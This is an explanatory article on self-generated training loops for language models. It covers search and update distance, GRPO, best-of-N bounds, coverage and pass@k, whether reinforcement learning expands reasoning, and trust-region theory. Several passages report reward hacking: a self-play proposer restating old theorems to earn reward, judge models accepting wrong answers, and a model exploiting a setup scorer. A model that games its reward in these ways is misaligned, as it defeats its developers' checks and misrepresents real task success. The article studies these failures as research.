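# How far a model should search from its own outputs when it trains on what it generates

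## What is a self-generated training loop, and how is its distance from its own outputs measured?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Developers first train it to predict text that people have written, and many then train it on text it generates itself. For example, the model might attempt a maths problem sixteen times. A program checks the answers, and the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are adjusted to make answers like the ones that passed more likely. The adjusted model then attempts the next problem. This repeated process is a self-generated training loop. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) notes that it has become a standard way to train reasoning where a program can check the answers.

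A self-generated training loop learns only from the candidates it examines. If they all resemble what the model usually writes, there may be little to learn from them. Candidates further from its usual outputs include solutions the model rarely finds, but also a lot of nonsense, some of which the checker will accept by mistake. Designers therefore have to choose how far from the usual outputs to search and how far each update can move the model. Both choices require a measure of distance, and the literature uses several that are easy to confuse.

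### One round, step by step

A self-generated training loop starts with a set of problems and a model, called the *base model*. Each round has four steps. First, the model *samples* one or more candidate answers to each problem. A *verifier*, the program or model that decides whether a candidate counts as correct, then *scores* each one, often as just 1 or 0. Next, the loop *selects* candidates by keeping some and dropping the rest, or by keeping them all with different weights. Finally, training *updates* the model to make the selected candidates more probable. The updated model writes the candidates for the next round.

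Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their version expert iteration and tried it on Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite edges. Their network, the apprentice, played against itself to supply positions. For each position, a tree search, the expert, simulated thousands of continuations and chose a move. The apprentice trained to imitate those moves, and the improved apprentice guided the next searches. The search does the scoring and the selecting, since every finished game of Hex has a clear winner. It can also find strong moves "potentially far away from the apprentice policy", the network's distribution over moves.

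In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) applied the scheme to a language model doing school arithmetic. They split each round into *policy improvement*, which turns the model's samples into a better set, and *distillation*, which trains the model to produce the better set directly. They compared three rules for policy improvement: keep whichever of 96 sampled solutions have the right final answer, keep the one of the 96 that a second network (a reward model) scores highest, or build the solution step by step, picking the best of 96 candidates for every step.

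Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest form of the loop. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled up to 100 solutions to each training problem and discarded any with a wrong answer or a miscalculation. They kept one solution for each distinct list of equations and trained only on those, weighting each equally. They ran a single round, and the models that supplied the samples stayed fixed. Pooling samples from several models worked best. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 41.7% accuracy on a set of school maths problems after training on its own samples, and 49.3% after training on the pooled ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared training on samples from one fixed model with an online version, in which the current model generates new samples throughout training.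 The two performed similarly early on, but the online version did much better once the current model had moved away from the one that generated the fixed set.

The same work introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that learns from failures too. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer gets an *advantage*, its reward compared with the rest of the group:

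$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. Suppose the group has 16 answers and the rewards are 1 or 0. If eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, it has an advantage of about 3.9 and the other fifteen have about −0.26 each, so a rare right answer has a strong effect on the update if it is sampled. If none or all are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

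In self-play the model writes the problems as well. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a proposer invents a task, a solver attempts it several times, and a Python interpreter or the proof checker Lean marks each attempt. The solver is rewarded for correctness. A common reward for the proposer is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeeded, applied only when s is neither 0 nor 1. This favours tasks that the solver can barely manage. The loop therefore searches over both tasks and answers. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists self-play systems without a mechanical check, which treat the solver's own majority vote as the truth or take questions and reference answers from documents.

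### Proxy rewards and exploits

A loop optimizes a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for what the designers want but can differ from it. Uesato and colleagues wanted sound reasoning as well as right answers, and had people check the reasoning. One of their models started from a five-example prompt and then trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right final answer. Of its test solutions with a right answer, 19.8% still contained a faulty step (7.9% if two raters had to agree on the fault, 31.7% if one was enough).

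A *reward exploit* is a candidate that earns a high proxy reward without doing the task. In one *CompassPlay* experiment, for example, the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved. It earned reward when training on its new theorem would push the solver's weights in the same direction as training on the old one. Restating the old theorem with the names changed pushes the weights in almost exactly that direction, and by the 75th iteration 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. The flaw was in the proposer's reward, and the verifier, Lean, worked correctly.

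The flaw can also be in the verifier. When no rule can check an answer, developers often ask a second language model to judge it, and these judges accept some answers they should reject. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* trains a model using only a judge's verdict as the reward and monitors the run with a separate gold checker that doesn't affect the reward. An answer that the judge accepts and the gold checker rejects is a candidate exploit. Selecting too hard on a flawed proxy is called overoptimization, and Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that drawing more samples makes it worse. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used fixed rules instead of learned reward models for its reasoning tasks, because the team had seen reward models exploited in large training runs.

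### Two units of distance

KL divergence and total variation distance both compare two probability distributions over the same outputs. For the KL divergence of q from p, draw outputs from q, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under q than under p, and average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions match and infinite if q produces something that p never does. Swapping q and p changes the result, and papers differ on which order they use.

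Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it equivalently as the chance that two draws, one from each distribution, differ when the draws are paired to agree as often as possible. By Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ KL/2, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance.

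Many training methods use the ratio of an output's probability after a change to its probability before because it is easy to compute, but this ratio doesn't measure how much probability the change moves. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes to a single token's probability. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100 but moves only about 0.01 of the total probability. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which is much closer to 1, but moves 0.19.

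### Search distance, update distance and drift

*Search distance* is how unlikely the candidates that a loop examines or keeps are under the model's ordinary sampling. Papers often report it as perplexity under the base model, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used this measure to argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the base model's own outputs, because the trained models' answers had the low perplexities of answers that the base model already tends to give. *SAGE* (2026) treats unusually high perplexity under the base model as the sign of a newly found approach. This is a working hypothesis, since an answer can also be improbable because it is garbled or an exploit. Perplexity also averages over length, so it can be low even when the whole answer is very improbable.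 A 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.2 has a total log-probability of −182 nats, and nearly any particular long answer is similarly improbable. Running a loop therefore requires an estimate of how probable a *kind* of answer is.

For correct answers the relevant quantity is *coverage*, the total probability that the base model gives to good answers. One can get at it by counting. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which for a problem with coverage p is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With coverage of 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@64 is 47%. In practice evaluators draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and use the estimator that *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) sets out:

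$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one, averaged over problems.

*Update distance* is how much one training step changes the model relative to the version that produced the data. *Drift* is the total change from the starting model after many updates. Small updates can cancel out or add up, so a thousand updates with a total variation distance of 0.001 each could leave the model where it began or replace its behaviour entirely.

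*DeepSeek-R1* shows how separate these distances are. To train its first model, R1-Zero, it sampled 16 answers per question at the model's normal randomness, which set the search distance. The model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and training split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the model had taken 15 steps since writing the answers. That gap is update distance, and GRPO limits it by removing the incentive to push an answer's probability ratio past a set range. A penalty with a small coefficient of 0.001 also discouraged KL divergence from a reference model. Training replaced that reference with the latest model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the penalty restrained only the change since the last replacement, not total drift.

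A model that drifts from its starting point can lose older skills even when the verifier is perfect, and KL divergence is a useful but rough predictor of how much it loses. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks with many different settings and measured how much older skill each one lost. A curve fitted to the KL divergence between the base and trained models, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variance in this loss in a toy image problem and 71% in language models. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on supplied answers, which they attributed to sampling from the model's own distribution, because this leads to solutions near the starting point. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO caused less drift and less forgetting, but the link between the two was looser, with a correlation of 0.52 and cases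 where more drift did not bring more forgetting.

### Ways to widen the search

A designer can move candidates away from the model's usual outputs by drawing more samples, raising the temperature, or prompting for different approaches. The designer can also add a tree search that looks ahead and improves on the model's own choices, or randomly change the weights and sample from the altered copies, as evolution strategies do.

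At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution and temperatures below 1 sharpen it. For example, suppose a model has three approaches to a problem and uses them with probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001.

| Approach | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.959 | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.733 |
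| Occasional | 0.041 | 0.099 | 0.185 | 0.243 |
| Rare | 0.00006 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.024 |

At temperature 1.5, the rare approach becomes almost nine times as likely. The chance of seeing it at least once in 16 samples rises from 1.6% to 13%. Reaching 13% at temperature 1 would take about 139 samples. The distribution as a whole hardly changes, with a KL divergence of 0.046 nats and a total variation distance of 0.094 between the two temperatures.

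The rare approach becomes nine times as likely whether it is a clever proof or a trick that fools the verifier. GRPO also treats the two alike afterwards. As *Which Loopholes Get Found?* observes, an accepted exploit on a hard prompt is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so it receives a large advantage.

The example makes temperature look more useful than it is in one respect. Real samplers apply it token by token, and Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) point out in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* that this changes the wording but not necessarily the approach. They took 1,833 programming problems that their model solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four samples per problem, the model solved 42 of them using ordinary sampling, 60 at temperature 1.5, and 155 when it first outlined distinct approaches and then followed one in each sample. High temperature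 can also make text incoherent, which is why the *DeepSeek-R1* team lowered it to 0.7 in a later stage.

Drawing more samples has limits too. When Yuan and colleagues increased the number of samples per problem from 1 to 100, their 7-billion-parameter model's distinct correct solutions rose from 1.2 to only 5.3. Their 33-billion-parameter model was right in 89 of 100 samples but produced only 2.8 distinct solutions. Raising its temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased that to 4.8 but resulted in six fewer correct answers.

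### How far best-of-N reaches

For the number of samples there is a formula. *Best-of-N* means drawing N candidates and keeping the one that scores highest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the resulting distribution stays within a fixed KL divergence of the model's own:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

That comes to about 0.64 nats for N = 4, 3.17 for N = 64 and 5.93 for N = 1,024. Raising N from 64 to 1,024 multiplies the sampling compute by sixteen but adds less than three nats.

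The growth is slow because selection can only pick from what the model has drawn. For an answer to be selected, at least one of the N draws must produce it, and the chance of that is at most N times the answer's ordinary probability. So best-of-N multiplies no answer's probability by more than N, and the logarithm of the ratio never exceeds ln N. Most selected answers gain less than a factor of N, which accounts for the subtracted term. If u is the fraction of the model's outputs that score below the selected answer, its density is N·u^(N−1), and the average logarithm of that density is ln N − (N−1)/N. For large N, each doubling of N adds about 0.69 nats, so reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples.

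Earlier papers had treated the formula as an equality. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer rarely comes up twice, as with long texts, but it can be far off otherwise. If a model answers yes or no with equal probability and the score favours yes, the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with N.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps every answer that passes, and its search distance depends more on the problem than on N. Beirami and colleagues show that keeping every sample that clears a threshold gives a KL divergence from ordinary sampling of exactly ln(1/w), where w is the share of samples that clear it. The divergence is 0.69 nats for a problem the model passes half the time and 4.6 for one it passes once in a hundred tries, so a loop with unchanged settings searches farther on harder problems. The share w also includes answers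 the verifier accepts by mistake. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand samples and fools the verifier equally often, the kept answers lie 6.2 nats from ordinary sampling, and half of them are exploits.

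## What can a model learn from outputs it already produces often?

A model that solves a problem in 30 of 100 attempts can learn to solve it in 90 without finding any new solutions. Training only has to make the correct answers the model already produces more frequent, which is called *sharpening*. How much sharpening can help depends on the base model's coverage of good answers.

### How coverage limits sharpening

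*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) presents a theory of sharpening for models that train without an outside checker. Such a model receives no new information, but the paper proposes that it can still improve because models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. For example, a model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer can be intractable. Sharpening does that search during training and stores the result in the weights.

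Their basic procedure is best-of-N, with the model scoring its own answers, followed by fine-tuning on the winners. In the proofs, the score is the log-probability of the whole answer, so the target y\*(x) is the most probable answer to prompt x. A *coverage coefficient* measures how hard the target is to find:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

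Here π_base is the base model's distribution over answers. If the target has a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, the coefficient is 100, the average number of draws needed to see the target once. The coefficient is averaged over prompts, and hard prompts dominate that average. If the probability is 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, the coefficient is 501.

Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples of at least the order of

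$$m \gtrsim \frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,(1+\log(C/\epsilon))}$$

where C is the limit on the coverage coefficient, ε is the share of prompts on which sharpening may fail, and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose between. The cost therefore grows almost in proportion to C, and a target that is ten times rarer takes nearly ten times as many samples. Best-of-N fine-tuning comes close to this minimum if N is of the order of C_cov/ε.

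That guarantee assumes that the network can represent the best-of-N distribution it trains to imitate, and it is useful only if the model's most probable answer is good. With an outside verifier, the most probable answer no longer has to be good, and the total probability of all the correct answers matters instead. The proofs don't cover that case, but the arithmetic of sampling leads to a similar dependence on coverage.

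A method that explores can sometimes avoid the limit. Huang and colleagues analysed a reinforcement learning algorithm with a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers. The number of samples it needs depends on how well the scores of some answers predict the scores of others, not on C_cov. For one simple family of models, this reduces the number exponentially. The proof assumes that the best answer is more probable than every other answer by a fixed factor, and Huang and colleagues call the example stylized.

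Their experiments used ordinary best-of-N, and for most combinations of model and task, 50 samples included a correct answer to most of the questions. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the most probable of 50 answers raised its accuracy on competition maths by 19% relative to always taking the most probable next token. Selecting answers by probability worked poorly in some other cases. On school arithmetic, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did worse as N grew, because short answers are more probable but leave out the working.

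### The arithmetic of rare successes

The pass@k formula also gives the chance that a group of samples drawn for training contains at least one correct answer.

| Success rate p | 8 samples | 64 samples | 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | ~100% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | 99.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 40% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

At a success rate of 0.001, more than 99% of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing from those groups under GRPO. Even a run that visits the problem 20 times, drawing 160 samples, has only a 15% chance of seeing a success if the rate doesn't change.

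*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) derives a similar barrier for the number of training steps. The number stays manageable if the base model gives the right answer with reasonable probability, but it can be exponential if the model does little better than guess uniformly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the idea by first training a model on the correct derivation, which had been missing from its outputs. Under reinforcement learning, that model quickly reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%.

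### Does training go beyond the base model?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* started a long dispute by comparing base and trained models on pass@k. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up when it gets enough attempts. Across several model families and maths benchmarks, trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but base models solved more once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

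With that many attempts, some right answers could be lucky guesses, so the team read the reasoning behind each model's right answers to the hardest school maths problems it had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The paper also found that distillation, which here means training on a stronger model's solutions, can extend what a model can solve.

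Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in their work on ProRL, a method of prolonged training. According to the summary in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they hold that reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve if it runs for long enough, and that the trained model stays ahead of the base model.

Both sides compare totals, which can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Suqin Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 epochs (passes through the training problems) and followed individual test problems. The model learned early in training to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Over the last three quarters of training, from epoch 5 to epoch 20,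 average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Suqin Yuan and colleagues attribute the narrowing of a model's solutions to updates on problems it can already solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight tries will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256 and only narrows the range of solutions. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. This requires a reward rule that, unlike GRPO's, still penalizes wrong answers when every answer in the group is wrong. The penalty shifts probability from those answers to others.

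It is hard to tell how much of this is new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all of 256 attempts 77% of the time, so the "unsolvable" problems probably include some that the base model occasionally solves. The team's full method weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k. On the 2025 AIME, a US maths competition with 30 problems, the method raised pass@256 by ten points, or three problems. On the three larger benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within 0.4 points of the base model's.

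### What twenty trained models gained

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they were trained from. These starting models were all *thinking models*, which write long reasoning before they answer. Tests limit the number of tokens, and a model that hits the limit before answering scores zero. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise a score just by making the model write less.

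Yang drew eight answers per problem and split each change in pass@1 into *finishing*, *reliability* and *reach*. Finishing is the part due to answering within the limit, and reliability is the part due to finished answers being right more often. For example, if a base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, and the trained model finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, pass@1 rises from 30% to 49.5%. Finishing accounts for 16.5 points of the rise (0.3 × 0.55) and reliability for 3 (0.6 × 0.05).

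Reach is meant to measure new knowledge. The calculation adds up the trained model's success rates on the problems that the base model finished and got wrong all eight times. It then subtracts the same sum with the two models swapped, and divides the difference by the total number of problems. The subtraction is needed because a model can easily fail all eight attempts at a problem it can solve. At a success rate of 5%, this happens about two-thirds of the time.

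At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from how often models finished within the limit, and the base models closed most of that gap when they had more tokens. On problems where the trained models had gained at 4,000 tokens, the base models scored 44% at that limit and 80% at 64,000, while the trained models scored 68% at 4,000. Sixteen of the 20 models had trained with limits that their base models rarely hit. All sixteen became more reliable on physics problems, by an average of 3.2 points, while how often they finished barely changed on average.

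Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and maths problems. Yang also checked 144 cases where only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The base model got 56 more attempts at each of 121 of these cases and solved 87. Most of the others disappeared on resampling or depended on the form of the answer, such as an option letter. Only five of the 144 were real differences in physics. Reach was higher for four of the five largest models than for any smaller one. Answer form explains part of this, but reach may still grow with scale.

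If reinforcement learning rarely finds missing knowledge, perhaps designers can supply it. Yang tried this on an 8-billion-parameter model that, out of 160 hard physics problems, solved at most 16 even once in eight attempts. Yang supplied the *setup*, the choice of physical principles and quantities that comes before any algebra. The five methods were:

- a hint in the prompt
- a teacher's full derivation
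- a written setup
- fine-tuning the model to begin with questions about the setup
- a reward for good setups

Each method changed the model's behaviour during training, but none of the four that Yang could evaluate clearly beat plain reinforcement learning on 87 new problems. The hint scored one point higher, which is within the noise, and the teacher's derivations scored five points lower. With the setup reward, the model exploited the scorer, so Yang couldn't measure the reward's effect. In a separate run, repeated practice on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on those problems from 10% to 28% but didn't help with the other hard problems. The experiments were small, with at most about 60 updates and mostly one run per method, so they are weak evidence of what supplied knowledge could do at a larger scale.

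### A trained model that stays ahead

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *AUXSPEC*. Their models write formal specifications, which are descriptions of what a program should do, in the language of the proof checker Lean. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on 19,500 examples and then used reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning beat the fine-tuned one at every k up to 256. At k = 256, it solved 96.3% of 300 test problems, while the fine-tuned model solved 85.7%. It solved all but one of the problems the fine-tuned model solved, plus 33 others.

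The fine-tuned model was still improving with more attempts, but the last three doublings of k added 5.8, 4.3 and 2.7 points. If the gains kept shrinking at about that rate, its score would level off between 90% and 93%. This rough extrapolation suggests that more sampling alone wouldn't close the gap.

The difference from Yang's result may come partly from the starting model. Yang's thinking models had already learned from stronger models' solutions, which had widened the range of problems they could solve. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned model got only 18.7% of specifications right on the first attempt, and they note that Liu and colleagues also saw the largest expansion where the starting model was weak. Fine-tuning had also damaged other skills. It had reduced accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 84.1% to 31.0%, and reinforcement learning on specifications and code brought it back to 69.3%.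 Some of the gain on specifications may also come from recovering abilities that fine-tuning had suppressed. Wang and colleagues report at most four attempts per specification for the model before fine-tuning, too few to tell whether this happened.

How much a model can expand the range of problems it solves depends partly on the domain. Suqin Yuan and colleagues' base model already solved 96.2% of MATH-500, a common maths benchmark, within 256 attempts per problem. That left little room for expansion, while Lean specifications left far more.

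Wang and Yang also define "new" differently. Wang and colleagues count a problem as solved after one success in 256 attempts, but a problem solved that rarely would add almost nothing to Yang's reach, which uses the success rate per attempt. Yang also excludes problems that the base model never got right if it left some attempts unfinished. Including these problems would raise reach above two points for only one of the models Yang rechecked, ProRL v2, at 6.7 points. ProRL v2, the successor to Liu and colleagues' model, also accounts for two of the five confirmed physics wins. These results somewhat support the case for prolonged training, although the number of training steps didn't predict reach across the models as a group.

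The reward may matter more than any of these. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit: 0.1 for an output that failed to compile, 0.2 for one that compiled but failed its tests, 0.4 for one that reached the final quality check but failed it, and 1 for one that passed everything. In 37% of the groups of specifications, no output passed. The model would have learned nothing from those groups with a pass-or-fail reward, but partial credit still distinguished better outputs from worse ones in 88% of them.

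Suppose 30% of a model's outputs compile, 10% of those pass the tests, and 3% of those that pass are fully correct. Only 0.09% of all outputs are then fully correct, so a group of eight almost never contains one, but 94% of groups contain at least one output that compiles. As training makes outputs that compile more common, outputs that pass the tests become common enough to reinforce, and eventually so do fully correct ones. The model still learns only from outputs it produces fairly often, but which outputs those are changes during training. Curricula that order problems by difficulty use the same principle, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) cites a proof that training in stages can reduce the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial.

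Neither study varies these factors one at a time, but together they suggest that pass-or-fail rewards mostly sharpen an already strong model, and that partial credit can improve a weak one well beyond its initial ability.

### How training loses rare answers

Training can make a model less likely to solve some hard problems even as its average score improves. If training cuts the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 0.1%, pass@1 on that problem falls by less than a percentage point, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%.

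*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that these losses are concentrated in "boundary prompts", which the base model gets right between roughly 0.2% and 10% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight samples contain no right answer. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so GRPO doesn't reinforce their wrong answers. The harm comes from updates on other problems, which change the same weights and concentrate probability on the model's usual approaches. The probability of a rare right answer can fall close to zero before the model has sampled it often enough for training to reinforce it.

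In Zhou's experiments, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on olympiad problems from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%. The decline was much larger on boundary prompts, where pass@256 fell by 39 points in a separate diagnostic set of 3,000 problems. The exact size of this loss is uncertain, because Zhou counts 654 lost boundary prompts but only 201 lost prompts of all kinds, and the two figures can't describe the same set of problems.

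As a safeguard, Zhou then stopped rewarding answers to any problem the base model had failed in all eight samples, and only penalized KL divergence from the base model on it. Pass@1 rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, and performance on boundary prompts no longer declined. Applying the safeguard to a random 70% of prompts did much worse, though Zhou ran that comparison only once. The safeguard preserved rare solutions but didn't create any for problems where the base model had practically none.

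*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves that coverage of good answers can deteriorate as the reward rises, even when the base model covers them well.

### The choices that training changes

If reinforcement learning only made likely answers likelier, a sampling method that does the same should give the same benefit without training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model whose pass@1 on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with GRPO. The paper applied power sampling to the base model, which aims to sample each whole answer in proportion to the fourth power of its original probability and so strongly favours answers that were already likely. Power sampling gained two to four points over ordinary sampling on MATH-500, but it had no consistent benefit on AIME, where the share of responses with no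 final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

Making likely answers likelier is therefore not enough on hard problems, at least with this sampler and a limit of 8,192 tokens. But GRPO didn't necessarily teach the model new solutions. A verifier selects correct answers from those the model already produces, and on a hard problem the correct answer is often not the most likely one.

Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points. Using the base model's most probable token at the same points of disagreement gave a pass@1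 of 14.7% instead of 18.4%, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's particular choices.

The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens in these answers. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so its share was roughly 250, enough to outline a solution. Each of these tokens also influenced everything the base model wrote after it, and the answers became nearly twice as long as the ones the base model wrote alone.

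The combination also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. So most of the gain in accuracy doesn't depend on the loss of variety that came with it, although the combination requires running both models for every token.

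## How far can one training update safely move the model?

A training loop uses scored samples from the old model to estimate how much an update will improve it. This assumes that the scores are still informative after the update, which holds for very small updates but can fail badly for large ones. A *trust region* is the set of models close enough to the old one for the estimate to be reliable.

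### Why old samples can mislead

The theory starts from an exact formula for how much better one model is than another, which Kakade and Langford published in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Suppose the old model has written part of an answer. The *value* of that partial answer is the average reward the old model would get by finishing it, and the *advantage* of a token is how much adding it raises or lowers the value. (GRPO's advantage is a cruder version, with one number for the whole answer.) As an answer grows, its value moves from the old model's average reward to the reward that the finished answer earns, and each token's advantage is one step along the way. The advantages therefore add up to the answer's reward minus the old model's average. Averaging over the answers that the new model writes gives the *performance difference identity*:

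$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}A^{\mu}(s_t,y_t)\Big]$$

Here μ is the old model, π is the new one, J is a model's average reward, and s_t is the text before token y_t. The original formula covers tasks that go on indefinitely. The course notes *Performance Difference Lemma* include this finite version as an exercise.

The average runs over answers from the new model, which doesn't exist until after the update. Trust-region methods therefore use a *surrogate* that needs only the old answers. It weights each token by how much more probable the new model makes it, but leaves the text before the token as the old model wrote it:

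$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{t}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}\,A^{\mu}(s_t,y_t)\Big]$$

The surrogate is accurate for tiny changes because its value and gradient match the true ones when the two models are identical. It becomes inaccurate for larger changes because changing early tokens also changes how often the model reaches each later situation.

Suppose the old model opens with approach A 90% of the time and gets half of those answers right. It opens with approach B 10% of the time and gets 90% of those right. An update raises B's share to 50% but damages the steps that follow B, so that only 20% of the B answers are now right. The surrogate counts the first change as a gain of 16 percentage points and the second as a loss of only 7, because it weights the drop in B's accuracy by B's old share of 10%. It predicts a net gain of 9 points, but the average reward falls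 by 19, from 54% to 35%.

### The penalty for distance

In 2015 John Schulman and colleagues put a limit on this error in their work on Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). They showed that the true improvement is at least the surrogate minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the square of D, the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions after any partial answer. It also depends on a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Language-model training normally has no discount, and without one the penalty is infinite. Qi and colleagues derived a version for answers of up to T tokens, where ξ is the largest absolute reward:

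$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\;\ge\;L(\pi)-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2$$

D is squared because the surrogate is wrong only when an update changes both one token's probabilities and what the model writes after that token. The change to the token's probabilities is at most D. The change to the later text is at most D for each remaining token, or (T − t)D after token t. Multiplying these two limits at each position and adding the products gives T(T−1)/2 times D², which the proof then multiplies by 4ξ.

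For answers of 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty at D = 0.001 is about 2. This exceeds the largest possible gain, so the formula guarantees nothing, even though no next-token distribution has moved by more than 0.1 percentage points. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 requires D to be about 0.00022.

Real training runs allow far larger changes. Qi and colleagues' method lets the probability of a sampled token move by 0.15 or 0.2 before it intervenes, and a D of 0.15 would give a penalty of about 45,000. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to training in practice. The theory gives a reason to limit distance, but developers have to find a workable limit by experiment.

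Qi and colleagues also proved a second bound, which replaces the worst case with an average:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\;\ge\;L(\pi)-4\xi\,\bar D$$

Here D̄ is the total variation distance summed over the tokens of an answer and averaged over the old model's answers. This bound is much tighter when an update changes only a few tokens. If five tokens in a 1,000-token answer each move by 0.005 and the rest don't change, the penalty is 0.1, compared with 50 under the first bound. If every token moves equally, the second bound is tighter only above a distance of about 0.002 per token. At that distance its penalty is already about 8, so it doesn't make the guarantee useful either.

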